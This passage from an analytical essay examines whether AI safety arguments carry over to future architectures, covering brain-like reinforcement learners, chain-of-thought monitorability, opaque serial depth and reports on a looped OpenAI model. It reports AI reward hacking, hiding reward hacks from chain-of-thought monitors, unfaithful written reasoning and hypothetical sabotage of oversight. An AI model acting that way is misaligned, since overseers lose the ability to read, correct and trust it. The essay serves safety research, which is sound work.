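If computation stopped being the bottleneck, governments could still regulate how people use AI or make developers liable for harm, but they would no longer have only a few companies to watch. The main objection to Byrnes here is that the first working version of a new kind of AI would probably be inefficient and need a large cluster, so watching a few companies might still work for some time.

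### Interpretability will carry over

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is doing from the numbers inside it. A common method takes the activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, and rewrites them as a sum of many components:

activations ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern, and each a is how strongly that pattern is present. Researchers fit the patterns so that nearly all the a's can be zero at any moment, then check which inputs activate each pattern. If one is active mainly in passages about fraud, for example, they can watch for it while the model handles somebody's accounts.

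This doesn't require a transformer or even text, but it does require that only a few of the system's many concepts matter at once. That is likely for any general AI, because no single task uses everything it knows. Some researchers also hope that different systems trained on the same world will represent it in similar ways. If so, researchers could learn to translate a new system's activations into concepts they have already found in a language model. This second idea is less certain. There is also no good reason yet to expect some other techniques to carry over, such as steering a model by adding a pattern to its activations.

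One clear failure of this kind in the history of AI is that reading a program's rules worked for MYCIN but was no use for neural networks. A change in technology could also help. One reply to *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* points out that language models are unusually opaque and that symbolic AI would be much easier to analyse.

Continual learning is a problem here too. A component that meant "fraud" in January might mean something slightly different by June if the weights kept changing, so researchers would have to keep finding the patterns again. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to keep developing new concepts, some of which might have no counterpart in any language model. The general method therefore depends much less on today's technology than any particular set of results does. (Reading a model's chain of thought is a separate technique, and it relies more heavily on how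 language models work.)

### Smooth scaling will give a warning

Language models have improved fairly steadily as they have grown larger, which encourages people to think that dangerous abilities will first appear in a weak form. On this view, an AI that can manage only parts of a cyberattack would come before one that can run the whole attack by itself, and people would have time to prepare.

The argument needs progress to stay on a familiar curve, and it needs people to notice the weaker versions. Even for language models, the warning is less reliable than the smooth curve for text prediction suggests. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, with no chance to correct a mistake:

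| Success at each step | Success at the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Smooth improvement gives useful warning only if testers measure the individual steps of an attack. If they measured only complete attacks, they would see almost no successes at first and then a rapid rise.

A different kind of AI could have a different curve. Kaplan and colleagues found such a difference between transformers and LSTMs, and Byrnes cites their result as a reason not to rely on today's curves. He expects the next kind of AI to go from apparently irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most. It might even do so within a single training run, before anyone had used a weaker version. If he is right, the absence of alarming behaviour in language models is not a sign that there is plenty of time.

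The five arguments compare as follows:

| Argument | Feature it needs | What follows without it | Who disputes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text gives models roughly human values | Models get most of their behaviour from imitation | Developers need another source of good values | Byrnes, for AI that learns mainly from rewards |
| Tests before release are informative | Weights stay fixed afterwards | Testing has to continue during use | Byrnes, who expects AI to keep learning |
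| Limits on computation make AI governable | Dangerous AI needs huge data centres | Regulators have too many groups to watch | Byrnes, though his critics expect early versions to be large |
| Interpretability methods carry over | Few concepts are active at once, and they are stable and similar across systems | Researchers have to adapt their tools or start again | People who expect new systems to form unfamiliar concepts |
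| Smooth scaling gives warning | Progress stays on a known curve and people notice weaker versions | Dangerous ability may arrive with little notice | Byrnes |

### Byrnes's case for a brain-like successor

Byrnes's main evidence that a very different AI is possible is the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, consists of roughly 100 million similar units, and the instructions for building the whole brain fit into a fairly small genome. People in prehistoric Africa had essentially the same brains as people today and no need to design rockets, yet their descendants invented farming, science and computers. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", an undiscovered learning method that language models lack.

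He then makes several estimates, all of which are his own guesses:

- **Computation:** about one gaming GPU (the chip that draws a video game's graphics) would be enough to train and run a human-level AI at human speed. He expects researchers to use at least ten data-centre chips in practice, which might take a couple of weeks.
- **Research:** 0 to 30 person-years of work would separate the first impressive version from superintelligence. For language models, the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* puts the same gap at millions of person-years.
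- **Date:** the new approach would probably arrive 5 to 25 years after 2025.

The research estimate is the strangest of these. His reason is that language models easily pick up human knowledge by imitation, so they become useful early and then have trouble getting far beyond what people know. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did with chess, so it would look useless for a long time. But he thinks that whatever finally let it reach human understanding would carry it past that level with a little more training.

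A long reply to the post disputes nearly every step of this. A simple idea can take years to get working. The essentials of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, but researchers needed many years to work them out. Weak versions of the new method would also come first, and developers would probably combine them with language models and imitation to make them useful sooner. The reply estimates that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times as much computation to reach a strongly superhuman level at Go as to reach a skilled human level. Somebody would probably have automated much of AI research on a far larger cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

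The single-GPU estimate looks doubtful for another reason. The Dwarkesh Podcast's notes on how efficiently people and models learn put the number of connections in a human brain at 100 trillion, compared with about 5 trillion weights in a leading model. If an AI needed one byte for each connection, it would fill the memory of about 3,000 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. This doesn't refute Byrnes, because he bases his estimate on what he thinks the brain computes, not on how many connections it has. But his estimate does require that a computer could do without most of those connections.

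The same notes support him on another point, since people become fluent after hearing or reading about 200 million pieces of language, far fewer than a model needs. But the notes also suggest that model size could explain this gap, because larger models learn more from the same data. A language model with 10 or 100 times as many weights might come close to human efficiency without any new learning method.

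Byrnes also considers the objection that if a much better method existed, somebody would have found it by now. He admits that such late discoveries are rare for profitable technologies, but gives a few examples, including wheels on suitcases. In 2025 he mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open despite a million-dollar prize, and doubted that billions of dollars would necessarily have solved it. Alpöge and Claude proved it the following year. Important ideas can still go undiscovered for decades, but this example also shows how quickly AI can change the search for them.

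The proof counts more heavily against Byrnes's expectation that language models would remain research tools, in the same category as programming software and Google, and not become researchers themselves. In mathematics that prediction has already failed. If language models can also do original AI research, they might well discover the successor he has in mind. He says he isn't sure this would matter to him, because he is concerned with what happens after the discovery.

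Byrnes's proposal is not the only one. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes Yann LeCun's alternative, JEPA, which predicts a compressed, abstract description of what comes next instead of every word or pixel. Such a system could lack some of the features in the table and keep others. Evidence against Byrnes's proposed successor therefore wouldn't show that the five arguments will still apply to future systems.

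### What his case borrows from reinforcement learning

Byrnes doesn't know how to build a brain-like AI, so he reasons from existing technology. He describes such an AI as a form of "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning" and says it will have more in common with MuZero than with a language model. MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and video games without being told the rules.

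In actor-critic learning, the actor chooses what to do and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. After each action, the program calculates

surprise = reward + γ × V(new situation) − V(old situation)

V is the critic's estimate, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose V is 5 for the old situation, the program receives a reward of 1, and V is 6 for the new situation. If γ is 0.9, the surprise is 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 1.4, so the critic raises its estimate of the old situation and the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action. A model-based program also learns how its surroundings work and can simulate plans before acting.

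Byrnes takes three features from this technology: a reward function written in code, a search for plans that score well, and no built-in tendency to copy people. He argues that an AI with these features would be ruthless unless its programmers found a way to prevent this. His evidence includes the experience of people who built such programs in the 2010s. For example, one program that played Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing.

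This argument follows the same three-step pattern. It says that present reinforcement learners exploit their rewards because of how they work, so superintelligence will do the same, but this follows only if superintelligence will work like them. Most people in the history of AI didn't argue for this kind of premise, but Byrnes does. He thinks the brain is itself a reinforcement learner of roughly this type. But he also says that nobody knows how the cortex works, and that today's reinforcement learning does well at games like chess and fails in many other settings. So he bases his picture of a powerful reinforcement learner partly on today's weak systems.

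Basing the argument on the brain also makes Byrnes's conclusion harder to defend, since most people aren't ruthless. He answers that evolution gave people social drives, perhaps through the equivalent of dozens or hundreds of lines of code, and that an AI won't have them unless someone works out what to write. This answer is coherent, but it makes his prediction conditional. Byrnes spends much of his time looking for those lines, and if he or anyone else finds them, a brain-like AI could be kind.

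Parts of his argument hold for more than one technology. If a reward depends only on what an observer detects, avoiding bad behavior and hiding it earn the same reward, in a language model as in MuZero. His point about irreversible plans is also fairly general. An actor-critic program evaluates a plan by the critic's estimate of its reward, and the real reward corrects that estimate only afterwards. If the plan is to rewrite the reward function, the correction comes too late. Any AI that learns from the results of its actions has this problem with actions it can take only once.

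### The 2026 restatements

In February 2026 Byrnes restated the argument so that it no longer depends on which kind of AI comes first. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* says that an AI can do impressive things in only two practical ways: by imitating people, or by searching for actions that bring about the results it wants, which he calls consequentialism. He then gives two possibilities:

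1. Language models continue to rely on imitation. They never get far beyond human knowledge, and superintelligence comes from some other kind of AI that relies on consequentialism.
2. Developers change language models until they can get far beyond human knowledge. They can do this only by making the models rely on consequentialism.

Either way, he expects the result to be ruthless by default. This improves the argument, because a critic can't answer it just by saying that language models will reach superintelligence. But both possibilities rely on the claim that imitation can't produce much new knowledge.

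A reader objected that people invent things, so a good enough imitation of people would invent things too. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment about a sealed box containing millions of language models and a simulated world. He thinks that even after the equivalent of thousands of years, the models would not have developed new sciences as people did. In his view, a model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but it can't imitate how Joe learns well enough to learn a subject nobody has taught it. If developers added a way to decide which new ideas to keep, that method would have to judge ideas by their results, and over time its influence would replace that of human text.

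That last step is the weakest. Scientists also keep the ideas that work, and most of them aren't ruthless. An AI could choose theories by whether their predictions come true without choosing how to treat people by what it can get away with. Byrnes would say that social drives restrain scientists. The reader suggested that a language model might learn something equivalent from human text and keep it while making discoveries. Nobody has run an experiment long enough to settle this.

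The same month, Byrnes told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that if he had to choose a number, he would put the chance of doom at 90 percent. He also admitted that what language models could already do would probably have surprised him, although he never had a strong view beforehand. He no longer says they will "plateau", since even chess programs keep getting better at chess. He now claims that language models will never match a brain in some respects.

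The new wording is more accurate but harder to test, because almost any success could belong to one of the other respects. His 2025 post did include a clear test of a central claim, predicting that no language model would ever, without any human help, write a business plan, found a company and build it to $1 billion in annual revenue.

Shapira had changed his mind slightly too. He had once expected that if someone asked an AI for a cup of coffee, it would try to take control of everything that might affect the coffee. After using Claude Code, which works on a programming task and then stops for instructions, he concluded that obedient agents were easier to build than he had expected. He didn't think this would last forever. Byrnes replied that more powerful AI would have a different disposition because it would be a different kind of AI.

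### How much safety research would transfer

If Byrnes is right about the successor, years of work on language models might seem wasted. Researchers already disagreed about how far such work applies to other kinds of AI. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) discusses an Anthropic study in which steps to reduce reward hacking also reduced deception and sabotage. Vie McCoy of OpenAI thought the result should make everyone take seriously the idea that alignment is solvable. The post calls the news hopeful but is less optimistic than McCoy.

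A more detailed argument from 2026 is about what would still be useful if the first AI able to take over were not a language model. The alternatives include AI that learns mainly by updating a memory, AI that combines networks with symbolic programs, and AI that learns to pursue goals before it learns much about the world. The argument rests on the assumptions that these systems are at least as capable as current models but not vastly superhuman, and that developers can still train them to do particular things.

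Researchers could then repeat much of this work on another kind of AI. Tests of behaviour alone don't depend on what produces the behaviour. Researchers could also rerun experiments in which they deliberately give a model a fault. In one, a team trains a model to have a hidden goal and other teams try to discover it. In another, researchers reward cheating and then check whether the model becomes dishonest in other ways. The results might differ, but researchers would already know which questions to ask and how to set up the experiments.

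Research could also help indirectly, by producing language models that people could trust to monitor a new AI, look for flaws in its training and help design it. A misaligned language model in the same position could sabotage the work or pass its own goals on to the new AI, so making language models trustworthy would be valuable even if they were soon obsolete. The models would also have to try hard on problems whose answers are hard to check, and report when they hadn't solved them.

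The argument has several acknowledged limits. Research on chains of thought won't help with an AI that doesn't write down its reasoning. A questionnaire that reliably identifies flattery in language models might predict nothing about another system. Faults that researchers deliberately introduce may differ from those that arise by themselves, and the difference could be larger in an unfamiliar system. Such a system might also be better at recognizing tests and behaving well during them.

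Much of the disagreement with Byrnes is about how long the new AI would stay at roughly human level. Rerunning a few hundred experiments is a good plan if it stays there for several years, but useless if it stays for only a week. Even Byrnes wants researchers to prepare methods for testing an AI in isolation before the new approach looks important, and some tools built for language models could help with that.

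He is more doubtful about using AI to supervise AI. In 2025 he thought language models were trustworthy enough but not competent enough to make a big difference. Their competence is now much harder to dismiss, but the o3 experiments give more reason to question their trustworthiness. He also argues that a supervisor would have to learn the new AI's ideas to judge them, which might change the supervisor's own aims. Keeping the supervisor's weights fixed would reduce that risk, but the supervisor might then fail to understand what it was supervising.

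More reliable language models would also be more useful to people who want to build the successor quickly. A company could use its models mainly for safety research, but if its competitors used theirs to build the successor, the company would have a strong incentive to do the same.

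## What happened to the argument that AI reasoning can be read?

Another safety argument is that transformers, because of how they are built, have to write down any long piece of reasoning, so people can read at least part of it. The researchers who made this argument in 2025 named the design feature it depends on and listed changes that could remove that feature. By the end of 2026, other researchers had worked out how to measure the feature, OpenAI had reportedly altered it in a leading model, and models could do much more than before without writing anything down.

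### Why a transformer has to write

About 40 researchers, many of them from competing companies, set out the argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025). They pointed out that information can move through a transformer only up, from one layer to the next, or sideways, from earlier pieces of text to later ones. To get a result from the top of the network back to the bottom, the model has to write it as a piece of text, which it then takes in along with everything before it.

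This limits how many steps a model can take one after another, but not how much it can do at once. Enough helpers can add up 1,024 numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, because each round halves how many numbers are left. But if each of 1,024 locked boxes contains the key to the next, opening them all takes 1,024 rounds, however many helpers there are. A transformer resembles a huge team of helpers with a fixed number of rounds. For a job like the boxes, it has to write down its progress and continue from there.

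The argument then goes like this:

1. The most serious harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, require long planning.
2. A transformer can do long planning only if it writes down intermediate results.
3. Models learn from human text, so they use words in roughly the ordinary way.
4. Therefore, someone who reads what a model writes has a chance of noticing a harmful plan.

Step 1 depends on what dangerous tasks are like, step 2 on architecture, and step 3 on training. The argument also follows the old three-step pattern of expecting future machines to share a feature of present ones. But Korbak and colleagues stated the premise that people usually leave out. They warned that models with new architectures might reason in vectors (lists of numbers) instead of words, and then "might not need to verbalize any of their thoughts".

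They also qualified their conclusion, noting that a model might write down only the harmless parts of its reasoning, and that some dangerous actions need very little thought, especially once people routinely trust models with important decisions.

### Need and habit

Models also write down reasoning when they don't have to. Some wrote "Let's hack" before cheating on a task, although they could perhaps have cheated without writing it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this propensity to think out loud from the need to do so, and say it is unclear how much of the early success at catching misbehaviour came from each.

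The distinction matters because a habit of writing out reasoning is easier to lose than a need to do so. A developer could accidentally weaken the habit by rewarding short answers, while the need disappears only if the model becomes able to do the task in fewer written steps, or with none.

Researchers can partly test whether a model needs to write out its reasoning by giving it the same task without letting it write. If it still succeeds, the writing was unnecessary. If it fails, it needed either the written notes or the extra computation that comes with writing them.

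Early results were encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) found that most leading models were fairly easy to monitor by reading their chains of thought, and that reinforcement learning had not made them meaningfully harder to monitor. Smaller models that thought for longer were easier to monitor, as the necessity argument would predict, since a smaller model can do less reasoning before it has to write.

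### Counting the unread steps

In March 2026, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind turned step 2 into something people could calculate. Their paper, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, defined opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a step people can read.

A simplified version counts each pass through a layer as one step. For a model with 60 layers, the count depends heavily on the design:

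| Design | Longest path between readable steps | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Once through the layers | 60 |
| Looped transformer that runs its layers four times before writing each piece of text | 4 × 60 | 240 |
| Network that carries a running summary across 1,000 pieces of text | 60 + 1,000 | 1,060 |
| Model that passes along unread vectors for 1,000 steps instead of writing | 60 × 1,000 | 60,000 |

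An ordinary transformer that writes 1,000 pieces of text also passes through layers 60,000 times, but a reader can look at the result after every 60. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add a more extreme case, a model with a permanent memory that nobody can read. Its depth has no limit, because the memory's contents could come from any amount of earlier computation.

Layers are a crude unit, since one kind of layer can do more than another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore break the network into basic operations with at most two inputs. A unit that multiplies four inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function takes four steps: one to multiply, two to add in pairs and one for the function. The true depth is that of the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes the same thing. Finding that circuit is usually impractical, so they calculate upper bounds. For Google's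 open Gemma 3 models, these are:

| Model | Approximate number of weights | Upper bound on depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Longer texts make even less difference. For the largest model, the bound on depth is 11,322 + 20 × log₂T, where T is the number of pieces of text, so doubling the text's length adds just 20 steps. Depth would therefore grow slowly as long as developers only made ordinary transformers bigger.

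Some theory also supports the idea that depth limits what a model can do. If a widely believed conjecture is true, shallow circuits can't solve certain problems that an ordinary step-by-step program solves fairly quickly. One of them is planning in Markov decision processes, the simplified worlds that Turner and colleagues used for their theorem about power. But this result is about what happens as problems grow, so we can't use it to tell which particular plans are too long for a depth of 11,662.

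The number also depends on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a step qualifies. One is to check whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that step alone. The other is to look at how developers trained the step, because one trained to imitate human writing will probably make sense to people. They warn that this training is weaker evidence of readability if developers greatly increase the later reinforcement learning.

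### DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma, also from Google DeepMind and released a few months later, was a good test of how much that choice matters. It starts with a block of random pieces of text and revises the whole block up to 48 times, until the text settles, rather than writing one piece at a time.

Between revisions, the model passes on the current text and, for each position, a vector that blends the candidate words. If it gives "cat" a probability of 60 percent and "dog" 40 percent, the vector contains both words even though the text shows only one. A later word can also influence an earlier one, and the model can revise its choices without leaving any sign of the change in the finished text.

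Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated the depth both ways. If nobody can read what passes between revisions, the upper bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B. If people can read it, the bound is 23,571, only 1.1 times as high. (The larger figure assumes all 48 revisions. In practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make it about a third as large.)

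To find out which figure was closer to the truth, Engels and colleagues removed most of the information from the vectors, keeping only the words with a probability above 3 percent at each position. The model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science, so it didn't need the rest for those tasks. The remaining words were mostly guesses at the final word in that position or one nearby. They also found in a set of monitoring tests that DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4.

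So a new architecture doesn't necessarily make reasoning unreadable, even if it seems much harder to read in theory. However, much of this result comes from DiffusionGemma's particular design, which pushes the vectors towards combinations of real words. Engels and colleagues warn that a different design, or a lot of reinforcement learning, could produce vectors that readers can't interpret.

### The reports about Astra

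On 1 September 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth" in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Recurrent depth is another name for a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times before it writes the next piece of text. The design is commercially appealing because studies have found that looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*).

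A looped model can still write a chain of thought. It just does more between one word and the next. Even so, the reaction was strong. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", according to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in vectors that people can't read.)

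OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He didn't deny that the model used recurrence. On the simplified count, if GPT-4 had a depth of 60, Astra's would be at most 120, while a model that reasons in unread vectors for 1,000 steps would have a depth of 60,000. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is not the kind of model people feared most.

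The figure didn't settle the matter. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to Pachocki's post. Several critics worried less about Astra than about the example it set. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, told Pachocki that even if OpenAI went no further, "others might". The worry is reasonable, because looping saves money and the technique itself doesn't limit a company to a factor of two.

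Pachocki and Greenblatt had both signed the 2025 paper, as TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out. That paper recommended that developers measure how well people can monitor their models, publish the results, and consider them before adopting a new architecture. The two men therefore agreed about what the argument depended on, but disagreed about how much a modest amount of looping weakens it.

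Pachocki also predicted that reading chains of thought might become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". This prediction was convenient for OpenAI, but researchers could check it.

### A measure of architecture alone

A week after the reports about Astra, Redwood Research, a non-profit where Greenblatt had worked, published a stricter version of opaque serial depth, followed by a full paper in November. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, wanted a number that companies could calculate before training a model and then publish. To get one, they replaced the judgement about what people can read with fixed rules. A step counts as readable if:

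- the model first learned to produce human-understandable output there, such as text or code;
- developers haven't added new symbols or vectors whose meaning didn't come from that first training;
- developers haven't changed the model so that it treats the output as some other kind of data.

DiffusionGemma shows why fixed rules are useful. Without them, a company could choose the more flattering of two very different figures. Under these rules, a step counts as unreadable if it mixes several possible words into one vector, even if researchers could work out what is in the mixture.

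Sheffield and colleagues found that among open models, depth has grown slowly in recent years and mostly follows the number of layers. They expect this slow growth to continue if companies keep enlarging ordinary transformers. A design that passes unread vectors along a whole text would increase depth sharply.

The measure deliberately ignores ordinary later training. If reinforcement learning turned a model's notes into gibberish, its measured depth would stay the same. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation to get a clear number, and they recommend using the measure in addition to direct tests of monitoring. It tracks the architectural premise, step 2 of the original argument, so a company could keep it constant even if the other steps no longer held.

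### What models could do without writing

Direct tests of Astra were worse for the argument than the model's depth would suggest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reported that Astra could do far more tasks than earlier models when it was stopped from writing any reasoning. These included tasks that require an immediate number as the answer, where the model can't include its working in the reply.

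When Astra was free to write, its chains of thought were also less informative than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had a second model read them and answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had changed its answer. Astra scored lower at most lengths. Most of the gap was due to Astra writing less, and sometimes nothing. The gap mostly closed when it wrote at length, but not everywhere. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers, but its written reasoning appeared to justify them independently. OpenAI concluded that Astra seemed to have "reduced propensity and necessity for verbalizing its reasoning".

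The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, roughly estimated the size of the change. According to Ifeng's news report on AISI's findings (2026), without written working, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested before could solve only problems that take about six minutes. Both figures are estimates of difficulty, and minutes of human work can't be converted into a number of layers. Still, an almost sevenfold increase is hard to explain by depth alone if Astra is at most twice as deep as a model from 2023.

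AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), added that some were weakening "faster than we anticipated". Seven months earlier, AISI had published a report on how such a decline might happen.

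### Scale and architecture

A model can come to need less written reasoning even if its architecture stays the same. Suppose a model with 60 layers uses six of them for each step of a problem. It can take ten steps before it has to write something down. If better training lets it do each step in three layers, it can take 20 steps, although its depth is still 60. If looping then doubles the depth, it can take 40. Someone who tracked only depth would see just one of these two doublings.

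OpenAI found evidence of both effects. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (10 November 2026) reported that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without writing out their reasoning, and that some architectural changes also help. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely pieces of text. Perplexity is another way to state the loss that Kaplan and colleagues measured.

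This finding is awkward because the whole purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity. Any company that makes its models better at predicting text should expect them to need written reasoning less. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence of the link and asked all the leading companies to publish their own figures. The link is a correlation, and companies usually improve several things at once. Still, a plausible explanation is that a model has to do more of the working internally to get better at predicting the end of a worked solution.

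Pachocki's prediction was therefore at least partly right. Monitoring did become harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. But his own company's study found that architecture can contribute, so the critics had reason to ask about looping. To separate the effect of looping from the other causes, OpenAI would have to compare Astra with an unlooped model that predicts text equally well.

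### What training does

Training can also change what models write without changing how much they need to write. One sign is controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about the content or style of its chain of thought. High controllability undermines monitoring because it makes the chain of thought a less trustworthy record of how the model reached its answer.

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that controllability was surprisingly low. It was somewhat higher in larger models, but it fell quickly with more training after pretraining. Researchers had found this reassuring pattern across many models, but six months later OpenAI found the opposite in Astra, whose controllability was much higher and rose during reinforcement learning. OpenAI was quite confident that the architecture hadn't caused the difference in controllability, but it didn't say the same about Astra's ability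 to work without writing. In November Wang and colleagues said that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can raise controllability.

Google reported a clearer example of a training effect in the safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a small experiment, training put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its chain of thought. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention there rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable run without this pressure, the share stayed about the same. Korbak and colleagues had warned about this effect in 2025, and it can happen in any architecture that writes its reasoning down.

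Developers can reverse some of this damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought contains information about its later answer. In three models whose chains of thought had become less useful, one of them because earlier training had compressed the text, the extra stage improved monitoring.

However, such training changes a model's habit of writing out its reasoning, and the necessity argument appealed to people because it didn't depend on habit. Extra training might lead Astra to write out its solution to a 40-minute problem, but Astra could still solve it without writing anything.

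## How can a reasoner test whether an argument depends on today's technology?

The researchers who argued that people can read AI reasoning also named the feature of transformers that their argument relied on. Other researchers could then measure that feature, opaque serial depth, and notice when it changed. Most arguments about AI don't come with this information, so a reasoner has to work it out. Five tests can help:

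1. List the premises, and replace each feature of current systems with a plausible alternative.
2. Ask whether somebody could have made the argument in an earlier era.
3. Look for the same property in other minds, and in other things that pursue goals, such as firms.
4. Repeat the supporting experiments on different architectures.
5. Write down in advance which technical change would alter the conclusion.

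A good argument to try them on is that pretraining teaches models to imitate people, so advanced AI will have roughly human values.

### Replacing one feature at a time

To be valid, the argument about values needs at least four premises:

1. Advanced AI will get most of its behaviour from predicting human-made data.
2. A system that learns to predict what people write also takes on the values they express.
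3. Later training will leave those values mostly intact.
4. The values will still guide the system when it is far more capable and meets situations nobody has written about.

Several features of the systems of 2026 make these premises plausible, and each feature could change:

| Feature today | Plausible alternative | Does the conclusion still follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer architecture | Another network that learns to predict the same text | Probably |
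| Mostly human-made data | Data from simulations | Only if the values come from somewhere else |
| Prediction comes first | Rewards from the start, as with AlphaZero | No |
| Pretraining supplies most of the behaviour | Reinforcement learning supplies most of it | Unclear |
| Weights stay fixed after release | The system keeps learning | Unclear |

The argument doesn't depend on the transformer. The LSTMs that Kaplan and colleagues trained also learned from human text, so if imitation teaches values, an LSTM could learn them too. The argument would be about as strong if a company replaced the transformer but kept the same data and training, but much weaker if it trained the transformer mainly on rewards.

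Changing one feature at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of features. For example, continual learning might be harmless in a system that keeps imitating people but harmful in one that learns from rewards. Five features with two options each give 32 combinations, which is a lot to think through, but only ten pairs of features to check.

A "no" in the table counts against the argument but not its conclusion. The table also can't include alternatives that nobody has thought of, so it is subject to Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives.

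### Robustness analysis

Scientists who work with simplified models use a similar test called robustness analysis, which the biologist Richard Levins described in 1966. Physicists can often use a well-established theory to work out how much error a simplification causes, but population biologists had no such theory. Levins therefore suggested studying the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If they all lead to a similar result, that result probably doesn't come from the simplifications. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," he wrote. Harris notes in *Epistemic value of independent lies* that philosophers still disagree about what this means and whether it is true. In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to measurements and other methods, as a general way to separate what is real from what the method produces.

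Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, explains it with predators and prey. In the simplest model, V is the number of prey and P is the number of predators:

change in V = rV − aVP

change in P = baVP − mP

Here r is the prey's growth rate, m is the predators' death rate, a is how easily predators catch prey, and b is how efficiently they turn food into offspring. Setting both rates of change to zero gives the average numbers, V = m/(ab) and P = r/a.

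A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m. If r is 1, m is 0.5, a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, there are 25 prey and 10 predators. If the pesticide lowers r to 0.8 and raises m to 0.7, there will be 35 prey and 8 predators. The increase in prey makes a farmer's problem worse if the prey are the pests.

The simple model puts no limit on how many prey the land can feed. With a limit of 100, the pesticide still has the surprising effect of increasing the prey, from 25 to 35, while the predators fall from 7.5 to 5.2. But the two populations no longer rise and fall forever, as they do in the simple model.

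Weisberg divides the method into four steps:

1. Find a result that a varied group of models share.
2. Find the common structure that produces it.
3. Work out what this structure corresponds to in the real world.
4. Check what would break the connection between the structure and the result.

This leads to a conditional claim. If prey growth mostly controls the number of predators, and predator deaths mostly control the number of prey, then a general pesticide will help the prey, other things being equal. Anyone applying this to a real field must still show that the field has that structure. Similarly, replacing the premises of the argument about values gives something like "if a system gets most of its behaviour from imitating people, and nothing later overrides it, its values will be roughly human". This doesn't establish whether future AI will meet those conditions.

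### Agreement among models with the same flaw

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected to robustness analysis in 1993. If we know that at least one of the models is true, a result they all share must be true. But if we know they are all false, or don't know whether any is true, their agreement is no evidence for the result. Modellers use the method because all their models are simplified, so it seems to fail in the very cases they use it for. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* explains that such a result could be false if every model in the family contained the same false component and that component produced the result.

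This can easily happen with AI. A researcher might find the same friendly behaviour in ten models of different sizes from different companies. But if all ten learned from much the same human text, the researcher can't tell from them how a model would behave without it. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the ten models would be worth about 1.2 independent ones by the formula for the futurists' forecasts. Wimsatt warned about this mistake, which he called "illusory robustness".

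Levins replied in *Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993) that a useful model has a core, which scientists believe or want to test, and other parts that they vary. If the core leads to the same result with every possible version of the other parts, then the core alone is enough for that result. If scientists have tried only some versions, their confidence should depend on how wide a range they covered. Levins added that scientists still need observation to choose the core and to test what follows from it.

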